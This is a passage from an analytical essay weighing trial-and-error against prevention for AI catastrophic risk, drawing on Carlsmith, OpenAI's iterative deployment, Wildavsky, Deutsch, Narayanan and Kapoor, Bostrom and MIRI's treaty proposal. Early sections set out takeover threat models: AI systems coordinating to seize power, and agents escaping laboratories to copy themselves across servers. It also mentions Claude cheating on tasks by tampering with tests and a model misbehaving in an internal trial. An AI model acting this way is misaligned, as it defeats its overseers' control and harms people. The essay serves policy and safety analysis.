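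AI agents have a coordination advantage when several of them could take over together and have the means to coordinate. For example, a government might use one AI system to defend its networks, another to run its drones and a third to supervise them both. The three could seize power together, though none could do so alone. Once they had acted, it would again be too late to correct the problem. Carlsmith expects this advantage to be harder to prevent, because the obvious way to restrain a powerful AI agent is to have other powerful agents watch it. People could try to stop the agents from communicating privately. They could also rely more on tools that have no goals of their own, or on technology whose workings they can verify.

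Agents with a short-term correlation advantage don't need to coordinate, as long as many of them grab for power at about the same time. A war might give them all the same opportunity, or one agent's open rebellion might encourage the rest to join in. Carlsmith considers this form even harder to avoid, because people might have only days to respond and cutting the links between the agents would not remove the danger.

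Agents have a long-term correlation advantage if, acting separately over a longer period, they could together leave people powerless. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and later a second agent does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. This form of correlation advantage leaves the most time for correction, and the first escape could be a survivable failure from which people learn how to stop the next.

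Whether humanity faces a single critical try depends partly on how power is distributed. If one system pulls far ahead of everyone, the outcome depends on its first attempt at takeover. If power remains widely spread, people may survive several attempts and learn from them. But spreading power among many AI systems helps only if they don't side with one another. Carlsmith notes that no individual human could take over the world today without others' cooperation, while some groups may already be able to take over their own countries. Armies are the obvious example, and some do seize power. He wonders how much of people's comfort about such groups comes from trusting their motives and how much from other obstacles, which might not hold back AI systems.

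The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that any attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no single moment when a system gains the advantage, only a series of systems with better and better chances. A company might also claim that its system is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, but it would then be making a critical try with respect to that claim, and an error in measuring the system's abilities could be fatal even if nobody had relied on its goals.

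One commenter thought Carlsmith had left out an important case, in which people lose control even though no AI system could have taken it from them. They might start some new process, such as using AI assistants to speed up research enormously, and let it continue even though it was going badly. The commenter wrote that people could learn enough beforehand to handle such a case, but he expected that they wouldn't. This is close to Christiano's worry about institutions, and better laboratory techniques would not address it.

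### Many short steps instead of a leap

In the most ambitious version of the optimistic argument, AI systems do much of the learning. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, proposes that developers begin with AI agents they can trust to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. These agents would build slightly more capable successors that people could also trust, the successors would do the same, and so on up to superintelligence. No system would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself, and the checkers would become more capable as the systems became harder to check.

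An agent that can manage only twelve-month tasks might still be able to train one for twenty-four-month tasks. One suggested method is to have many of the weaker agents jointly grade the stronger one's work. Another is to set problems whose answers only the grader knows, such as forecasts of events that have already happened, so that a weaker agent can check a stronger one's answers.

Commenters replied that the plan assumes what it needs to prove, that people can trust the first agent. One pointed out that the AI model Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch, because a program can check whether the model tampered with the tests. But if the task is alignment research, the overseer has to judge whether a proposed change makes a system more obedient or only better at avoiding oversight. The post's author answered that the first agent need not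 be much more intelligent than people or do much more work than they could evaluate, and said it was unclear whether such an agent would be trustworthy.

Shorter steps also mean more handovers. If each handover has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving the system's trustworthiness, the chance that it survives twenty handovers is only about 82 per cent. The plan's defenders expect better because they think partly trustworthy systems would build more trustworthy ones, so that early faults would shrink as the process went on. Nobody has yet shown whether faults would shrink or accumulate along a chain of AI systems.

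### OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI has based a policy on similar reasoning. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases a system, sees how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable system. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Yudkowsky fears the same scenarios but does not think weaker versions can do as much to prevent them.

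The policy grew out of two early language models. OpenAI (2024) told an American government agency that it released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and published the full model after seeing no significant misuse. It then offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as an online service, partly to earn money for its research and partly because it could change or restrict access if harmful uses appeared. A company cannot do that once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The online service is the better experiment by Popper's standard because the company can reverse it.

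OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest defence of the policy. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, which people could prepare for only by practising on present systems, treating them with far more caution than they seemed to need. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." But it cautioned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a future model's risks became unacceptable, the company might restrict the model to trusted users, or release things the AI had made without releasing the AI itself.

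Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new account tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint about the history has some basis, because the 2025 statement gives GPT-2 as an example of the old, cautious approach, but a year earlier OpenAI had described the same release as a gradual experiment that gave people time to assess each stage.

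Another objection came from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. OpenAI had named "embracing uncertainty" as a principle and treated it as a reason to learn from real use. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing extinction. The two positions conflict less over chatbots than over superintelligence. People can expect to survive the release of a weak chatbot, and reasoning alone cannot show how the public will misuse it. It is harder to say when a developer should stop releasing systems to learn from them.

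OpenAI's view that progress is gradual doesn't settle whether survivable failures can teach enough, because a gradual process can still end in a single decisive try, as it did for France in 1940. A company may learn a lot from millions of users about fraud, bad medical advice and software faults, but none of those users gives its AI system a real opportunity to take over.

### How OpenAI's wording changed in 2026

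In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the policy one of the most important things the company had figured out, and promised that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). He also extended it to society as a whole, which would have to adapt to each new level of AI, for example by preparing defences against engineered diseases. He said that this was not meant to be the company's only safety strategy, and that developers and governments would probably sometimes have to make sure they had solved serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) observed that the new principles put less emphasis on AGI than the company's 2018 version and more on a broad rollout.

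By July, "deployment" could mean an internal trial at OpenAI, which had given some of its staff a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presented this as support for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The episode does support learning from small, closely watched trials, but it also shows that a developer's pre-use tests can miss important faults, as Yudkowsky would expect. Such a miss would matter far more in a trial the company could not suspend.

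In September OpenAI began to describe a step that it should not learn about by trial and error. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, and that developers should coordinate a slowdown when necessary. Later that month the company said of AI self-improvement without human involvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely," as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

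At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as their confidence in safety grew. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the systems are doing.

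This is a considerable change from 2025, when OpenAI mainly stressed what it could learn from use. Under the November proposal, a developer must show that the next level is safe before moving to it. But the evidence would still have to come largely from systems below the threshold, so it would be reliable only to the extent that findings from those systems apply to the next. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published, and that Pachocki admits they are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

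### How much learning would be enough

People learn something from weaker systems if the experience reduces the chance of failure at a critical try by any amount, but they learn enough only if it reduces that chance to a level they can accept, which is a far stricter standard. If people would accept a total risk of 1 per cent across five equally risky and independent critical tries, each try could have a chance of failure of no more than about 0.2 per cent.

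About 1,500 independent tests without failure would justify 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 0.2 per cent. An AI company can easily run that many. But the calculation applies only to the conditions tested, so even another million tests of the same kind would not establish the failure rate once conditions change.

Those who expect survivable failures to teach enough would therefore have to show that the fatal kinds of failure appear earlier in milder forms, and that remedies found in weaker systems still work in stronger ones. Developers could gather evidence for this by predicting in writing how each new system will behave in situations its predecessors never faced, and publishing how often they were right. Given Christiano's concession about institutions, companies would also have to hold back when the predictions fail.

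The pessimists would have to show much less to justify waiting than to establish that disaster is nearly certain. For near certainty, they would have to show that some problem will probably, and not just possibly, stay hidden until the critical try, or that the remedies will probably fail, and that the systems people end up with would then be deadly. But a government that thought the chance of disaster was 10 per cent could reject nearly everything Yudkowsky says about the odds and still refuse to let a company make the attempt.

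## The fallibilist argument against relying on prevention

A government that refuses permission could also be making a mistake, and it might never find out. Doctors can count the patients injured by a harmful drug, but nobody can name the people who died because a good drug arrived ten years late. For this reason, some fallibilists think catastrophic risk makes open trial and error more necessary. They argue that a society that tries fewer things learns less, and so copes badly with dangers nobody predicted.

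### Trial without error

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is the fullest statement of this argument. It compares two strategies for keeping people safe, anticipation and resilience. In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. Resilience is the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, gives examples from medicine. A rule that bans a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease gives a society resilience.

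Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for the demand that people prove something safe before they try it. People often can't get that proof without a trial, so the demand amounts to a ban, which leaves them exposed to whatever hazards the new thing would have reduced. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990) reviews Wildavsky's book and sets out three principles behind this argument. The first is that nobody can be certain what an action will do. The second is that harm and safety come from the same things, as when a vaccine protects millions of people and injures a few. The third, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. In a market, for example, some firms go bankrupt and others learn from their failures, unless the government rescues every large firm that gets into trouble.

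He wanted policymakers to look for the greatest net benefit instead of the least harm. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, he thought a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills. A rule can kill people by making them poorer, because wealth buys better food, housing and medical care.

Wildavsky supported this with a comparison of two earthquakes, which *Carrying the Fire* quotes. One struck Los Angeles in 1971 and killed few people. A slightly weaker one struck Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, the next year and by his account killed tens of thousands. Most estimates for Managua are lower, between about 5,000 and 11,000, but still far above the toll in Los Angeles. Wealth explains part of the gap, and so does anticipation, which Californians had learned from an earlier failure. After an earthquake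 at Long Beach in 1933, the state required builders to allow for earthquakes, and most of those who died in 1971 were in a veterans' hospital where the buildings that collapsed were older than the rules.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. A town that floods every spring should build a levee. If people lack either kind of knowledge, he thought, they will spend much of their money on the wrong dangers and have less left for coping with the real ones. Within days of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, he denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident had refuted him (Wildavsky 1979). Accidents, he argued, only show that risk is part of life. The accident destroyed the reactor but released little radiation, so it was the kind of failure his argument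 allows for.

### Failures that resilience cannot absorb

Many of Wildavsky's examples concern pollution, industrial chemicals and safety at work, where an error hurts some people and leaves many others to learn from it. He argued that society keeps getting safer even as people introduce new hazards, so the innovations that bring those hazards must save more lives than they take. Short answered that many of these hazards were newly discovered rather than new, and that public health had improved partly because governments monitored it in anticipation of trouble. Wildavsky's inference is weaker still for catastrophes. Only a surviving society can measure its gains in safety, so people would see a long record of gains even on the day before an irrecoverable failure.

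Short also pointed out that damage to the natural world had built up over centuries and might be nearing a threshold beyond which nature could not recover. Resilience doesn't help much with this kind of harm, because people may get little warning before the threshold and have no remedy after it.

In the book, Wildavsky does agree that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thinks resilience is usually better. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in that situation would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The passage makes the choice of strategy depend on whether people could recover, but it is not a general endorsement of prevention, because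 it is partly about how the world looks to people who have lost confidence in their institutions.

Wildavsky's test of predictability and knowledge leaves out whether anyone would survive to recover, which matters greatly when someone applies the test to AI far more capable than people. Nobody can reliably predict what such a system would do, and nobody knows how to make it safe, so the test favours resilience, even though nobody could recover if the system killed everyone. The rule of sacrifice has the same limit, because it needs parts that can fail separately while the whole survives. Short points out that backups work only if they don't fail for the same reason as the thing they back up. They would fail for the same reason in Carlsmith's example of several AI systems seizing power together.

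Wildavsky wrote that people must sample the unknown "in small doses" to keep their ability to cope with surprises. His argument supports letting a company release a chatbot that may give bad legal advice, because that is a small dose. It doesn't support letting the company run a system that might overpower humanity, unless someone can show that this would be a long series of small doses.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

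David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, makes a more general argument that builds on Popper's account of knowledge as guesses that people improve by criticism. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch writes: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He means this to explain failure, not to promise success. If no law of nature forbids people to cure a disease or deflect an asteroid, they fail only because they don't yet know how. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that progress could in principle go on forever.

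Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because their theory covers everything that affects it. Forecasting events that depend on future discoveries is prophecy, because nobody can foresee a discovery in detail without having already made it. In 1900, for example, nobody could have estimated the chance of a nuclear war. Deutsch used this reasoning against the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 had given civilisation about even odds of surviving the century. Deutsch thought such forecasts tend towards pessimism, because the forecaster can imagine some of the new dangers but not the knowledge people will create to deal with them.

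He rejects the precautionary principle for a related reason. A rule against doing anything not known to be safe assumes that people are safe if they carry on as before, which nobody knows. The dinosaurs died out even though they had carried on as before. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, the first time people had measurably changed the path of an object in space. If governments had halted rocketry in the 1940s because of its real dangers, humanity would not have this defence against asteroids.

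The fallibilist argument is a good one against stopping the growth of knowledge forever, but a much weaker one against delaying a particular technology. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If that is a fair guide to the natural dangers facing humanity, the chance that they end the species in a given decade is around 1 in 100,000. A ten-year delay would therefore add very little natural extinction risk, even if the delayed technology would have removed all of it. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are probably much greater dangers, and delaying AI would do more harm if AI would reduce them than if it would make them worse. Some people whom an earlier cure might have saved would also die because of a delay. Those deaths are irreversible, but humanity would survive the mistake and could lift the restriction.

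The argument from prophecy also applies to optimists. If nobody can foresee future knowledge, nobody can foresee that people will find a way to control a powerful AI system before they need it. Deutsch writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". Even if knowledge grows quickly, people may learn how to create a danger before they learn how to control it. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and the United States exploded a bomb in July 1945, but eighty years later nobody has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. Deutsch expects open societies to stay ahead of those who want to destroy them, because criticism lets them learn faster. That may usually be true, but Bostrom, in his later work on a "vulnerable world", raises the possibility of a discovery so destructive that being ahead would not help.

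Deutsch's ethics gives a reason for restraint. In a dialogue in the same book, he has Socrates suggest that all other moral rules may follow from one, which is not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes. A company that runs a system with a real chance of killing everyone risks destroying those means. A government that bans research, punishes critics and never reviews the ban also breaks the rule. A temporary limit on one kind of system is much easier to reconcile with the rule, if researchers stay free to argue that the limit is wrong and officials can remove it. Someone who accepts the rule therefore has to ask which action is more likely to leave people unable to correct their mistakes, and Deutsch offers no way of estimating that.

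### Whether AI systems can create explanations

Deutsch and some other followers of Popper, who call themselves critical rationalists, have a separate argument about AI, which starts from the difference between people and programs. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes Deutsch's view that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers", meaning beings who can create explanatory knowledge. An explanation gives the reason something happens, whereas a rule that only predicts when it happens may fail as soon as conditions change.

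*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, written by an opponent of this position, gives one of the clearest summaries of it. Critical rationalists divide AI into two kinds. In their view, present systems solve set problems by set methods. These systems may do harm but cannot be creative opponents. A true general intelligence would be creative, so it would be a person, and its goals would be ideas that it could criticise and improve. Fixing its values in advance would either break its creativity or enslave it. Critical rationalists think people should instead raise such beings as they raise children, with education and moral argument. They accept that a powerful AI could get stuck on a bad idea for a while and do a lot of damage, but they don't think disaster is the likely outcome.

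That response agrees that an AI's goals would be ideas and would change, and says that alignment should not mean freezing anyone's present values. The disagreement is over how a mind criticises its goals. A student deciding whether to become a doctor may ask whether medicine would make him happy, save lives, earn him money or please his parents, and each of these questions judges the goal by something else he cares about. If someone tells him to paint things orange instead, because the world would then contain more orange things, the argument is valid but does not move him. He can also question why he wants money, but he will again use other goals to judge it. On this account, an AI that began with goals unlike human ones could criticise them for ever without coming to care about people.

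The reply shows that criticism alone doesn't guarantee good values, but not that bad values are likely. How likely they are depends on the goals that training initially gives a system. Deutsch also thinks there are moral truths to discover, and he could say that any mind that wants to learn has a reason to protect the means of correcting errors. But an AI could protect its own means of correcting errors and still regard people as an obstacle.

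Present AI systems might still cause a catastrophe even if critical rationalists are right that they create no explanations. Viruses evolved without anything creating explanations, and some have killed tens of millions of people. An AI system that could design a pathogen or break into a power grid would be dangerous whether or not it understood why its methods worked. When OpenAI's model misbehaved in the July 2026 trial, its developers had to respond without first settling whether it was creative.

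The evidence on creativity is mixed. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that a 1969 method needs. This was new and useful knowledge, but people had chosen the problem and a program scored each attempt, so a critical rationalist could call it a successful search rather than an explanation. Later that year, in a conversation in Berlin, Sam Altman asked Deutsch about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could say why it had chosen the problem and how it had worked on it. Deutsch said he thought that would change his mind.

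In summer 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary research, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their own essays, lists the study under the heading that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents' failure fits Deutsch's distinction, but two projects in one field are limited evidence, and a system that fails at research this year may succeed next year.

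### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a version of the fallibilist case that doesn't depend on any theory of creativity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They expect the same of AI, because a new method has no effect until companies build products from it and people and organisations then change how they work.

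Electric power shows how slowly people can adapt to a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electricity. They gained a lot once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. By August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

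Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not let the cars learn by crashing. Each round of testing had to be safe enough to justify a slightly larger one. If all dangerous uses of AI spread this gradually, delays in responding would be less of a worry, since regulators would have years to notice faults.

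Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual adoption to expose systems with bad goals. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of something important. This addresses the worry that a machine will take its orders too literally, but it does less to address the worry about deception. A system that understood its situation might follow the rules for years, like Yudkowsky's borrower waiting for a larger loan. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and say developers have the advantage of being able to look inside the system. The value of that advantage depends on how well anyone can interpret what they see.

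Narayanan and Kapoor use one example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. Yet hospitals adopted the tool, and its faults became apparent only in use. The medical profession could learn from the failure because each patient was a separate trial.

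*AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience over nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, such as by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. The limits would also leave many businesses dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences at the points where attacks arrive. An AI model cannot determine whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it.

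"AI as Normal Technology" regards catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's goals lead it to cause disaster, as a speculative risk, meaning its true probability may be zero. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled the impact out. While the estimate stood at 2 per cent, it would have been foolish to do anything that made the asteroid harder to deflect. Some of the policies the paper favours could similarly make an AI catastrophe harder to prevent. The paper admits that open models would help people if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. It recommends pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that changes course can restrict only future models, not those already published.

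The most direct objection comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough that arguments about what it cannot do no longer apply. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent this, because AI companies would be using AI to build better AI. These companies have strong reasons to adopt it early, as OpenAI did in its July trial.

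In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. (*AI 2027* is a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project in which AI transforms the world within years.) Both camps agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that AI should not improve itself without outside monitoring. So Narayanan and Kapoor accept some prevention where an error might be irrecoverable, although they consider such errors much less likely than their opponents do.

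### What a few months are worth

Slow adoption gives even less protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers in hacking and biology might justify keeping some models off the market. Against misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders and on how well society prepares.

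They object to restricting models mainly because it would delay the spread of dangerous abilities so briefly. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To hold back dangerous abilities for longer, a government would have to control research and publication more and more tightly. They cite the 1990s, when American officials tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

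Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these programs, including criminals, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this sort were painful. When computer worms were new, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Both expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk again.

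Resilience suits these losses because a country can recover from them, but it suits biological threats less well. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can track hazardous materials, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but both measures are prevention applied at a later step. If someone gets past the checks and releases a disease that spreads easily, the remaining defenses are vaccines, hospitals and quarantine, which would have to work before too many people had died.

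Resilience also depends on governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust governments to provide it. They write that vetoes and procedures have been accumulating for decades and have harmed American policymaking, and that federal action has been disappointing even on measures that both camps support, such as audits of AI companies. Restrictions appeal to officials partly because a president can impose them alone. Anyone who opposes restrictions because resilience would work better therefore has to show not only that the government should fund resilience but that it will.

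Much of the fallibilist case holds despite these objections. Most uses of AI today could fail without threatening anyone's ability to learn from the failure, and a general demand for proof of safety would sacrifice much knowledge for little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a country which relies only on restrictions will be defenceless when someone evades them. But none of this shows that people should take a risk they might not recover from, and Wildavsky's and Deutsch's brief remarks on such risks support preventing them.

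A delay of a few months may also be worth more than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. They concede that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Suppose a power company needs three months to repair a flaw that a new model can find. Delaying the model's release by four months would prevent an attack through that flaw if the company used the time to repair it, but a two-month delay would be too short.

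## Strong prevention and whether its own mistakes can be corrected

Delaying a technology for a few months helps only if someone can build a defence in that time. Some dangers might allow less time or have no defence, so people who expect such dangers want much stronger prevention. Nick Bostrom made the most general case for stronger prevention seventeen years after his paper on existential risks.

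### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck.

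His main example is a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it was. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Police might have confiscated glass and batteries, but a few nihilists and extortionists would still have destroyed many cities.

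Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

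Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Most of humanity could survive such a disaster and learn from it, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention would cause an irrecoverable failure.

An invention could devastate civilisation by putting mass destruction within reach of so many people that some would choose it, as with the easy bomb. It could also tempt a few powerful states to attack. If the superpowers had been unable to hide their missile submarines, each would have had a reason to strike first, because doing so might have prevented retaliation. Bostrom adds in a note that a race to build superintelligent machines could be similar, because the leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Millions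 of ordinary choices could also cause the harm. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, for example, people driving cars and heating houses might warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees. Finally, careful people might cause a disaster that none of them had foreseen, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests how people could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with deserts of magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one strong spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface burning. The inhabitants would never have seen a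 fire, and the idea would sound absurd to them until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a long run of harmless inventions is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

### Policing and world government

Bostrom argues that milder remedies would not work in general. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from an easily made bomb. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, so he estimates that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

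He concludes that a general defence would require two things no society has: preventive policing good enough to stop virtually every attempt at mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would also be needed if a single state could endanger everyone by refusing to police its own citizens.

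Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a surveillance system, because the system would take many years to build and a blogger might explain tomorrow how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. The response delay *D* would then be years, while *R*, the time before the harm becomes irreversible, might be hours or days. Governments could shorten *D* by building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on for its own purposes.

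Bostrom says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say that this reason outweighs the ones against, though readers often take the paper as a recommendation. He considers the reasons against weighty and mostly leaves them to others. He also thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories.

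### A halt to superintelligence

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposes strong prevention for one technology, superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty starts from the claim that if anyone builds such AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. In the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the halt, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

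Governments would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. That is slightly less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

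To check compliance, governments would track down the world's AI chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, so they would need about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Intelligence agencies would use power consumption, supply records and informants to look for hidden clusters. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

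Governments would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. The paper says such bans are normally a bad idea, but it cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and someone could train it unnoticed on 16 chips. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, partly by interviewing them and encouraging whistleblowers.

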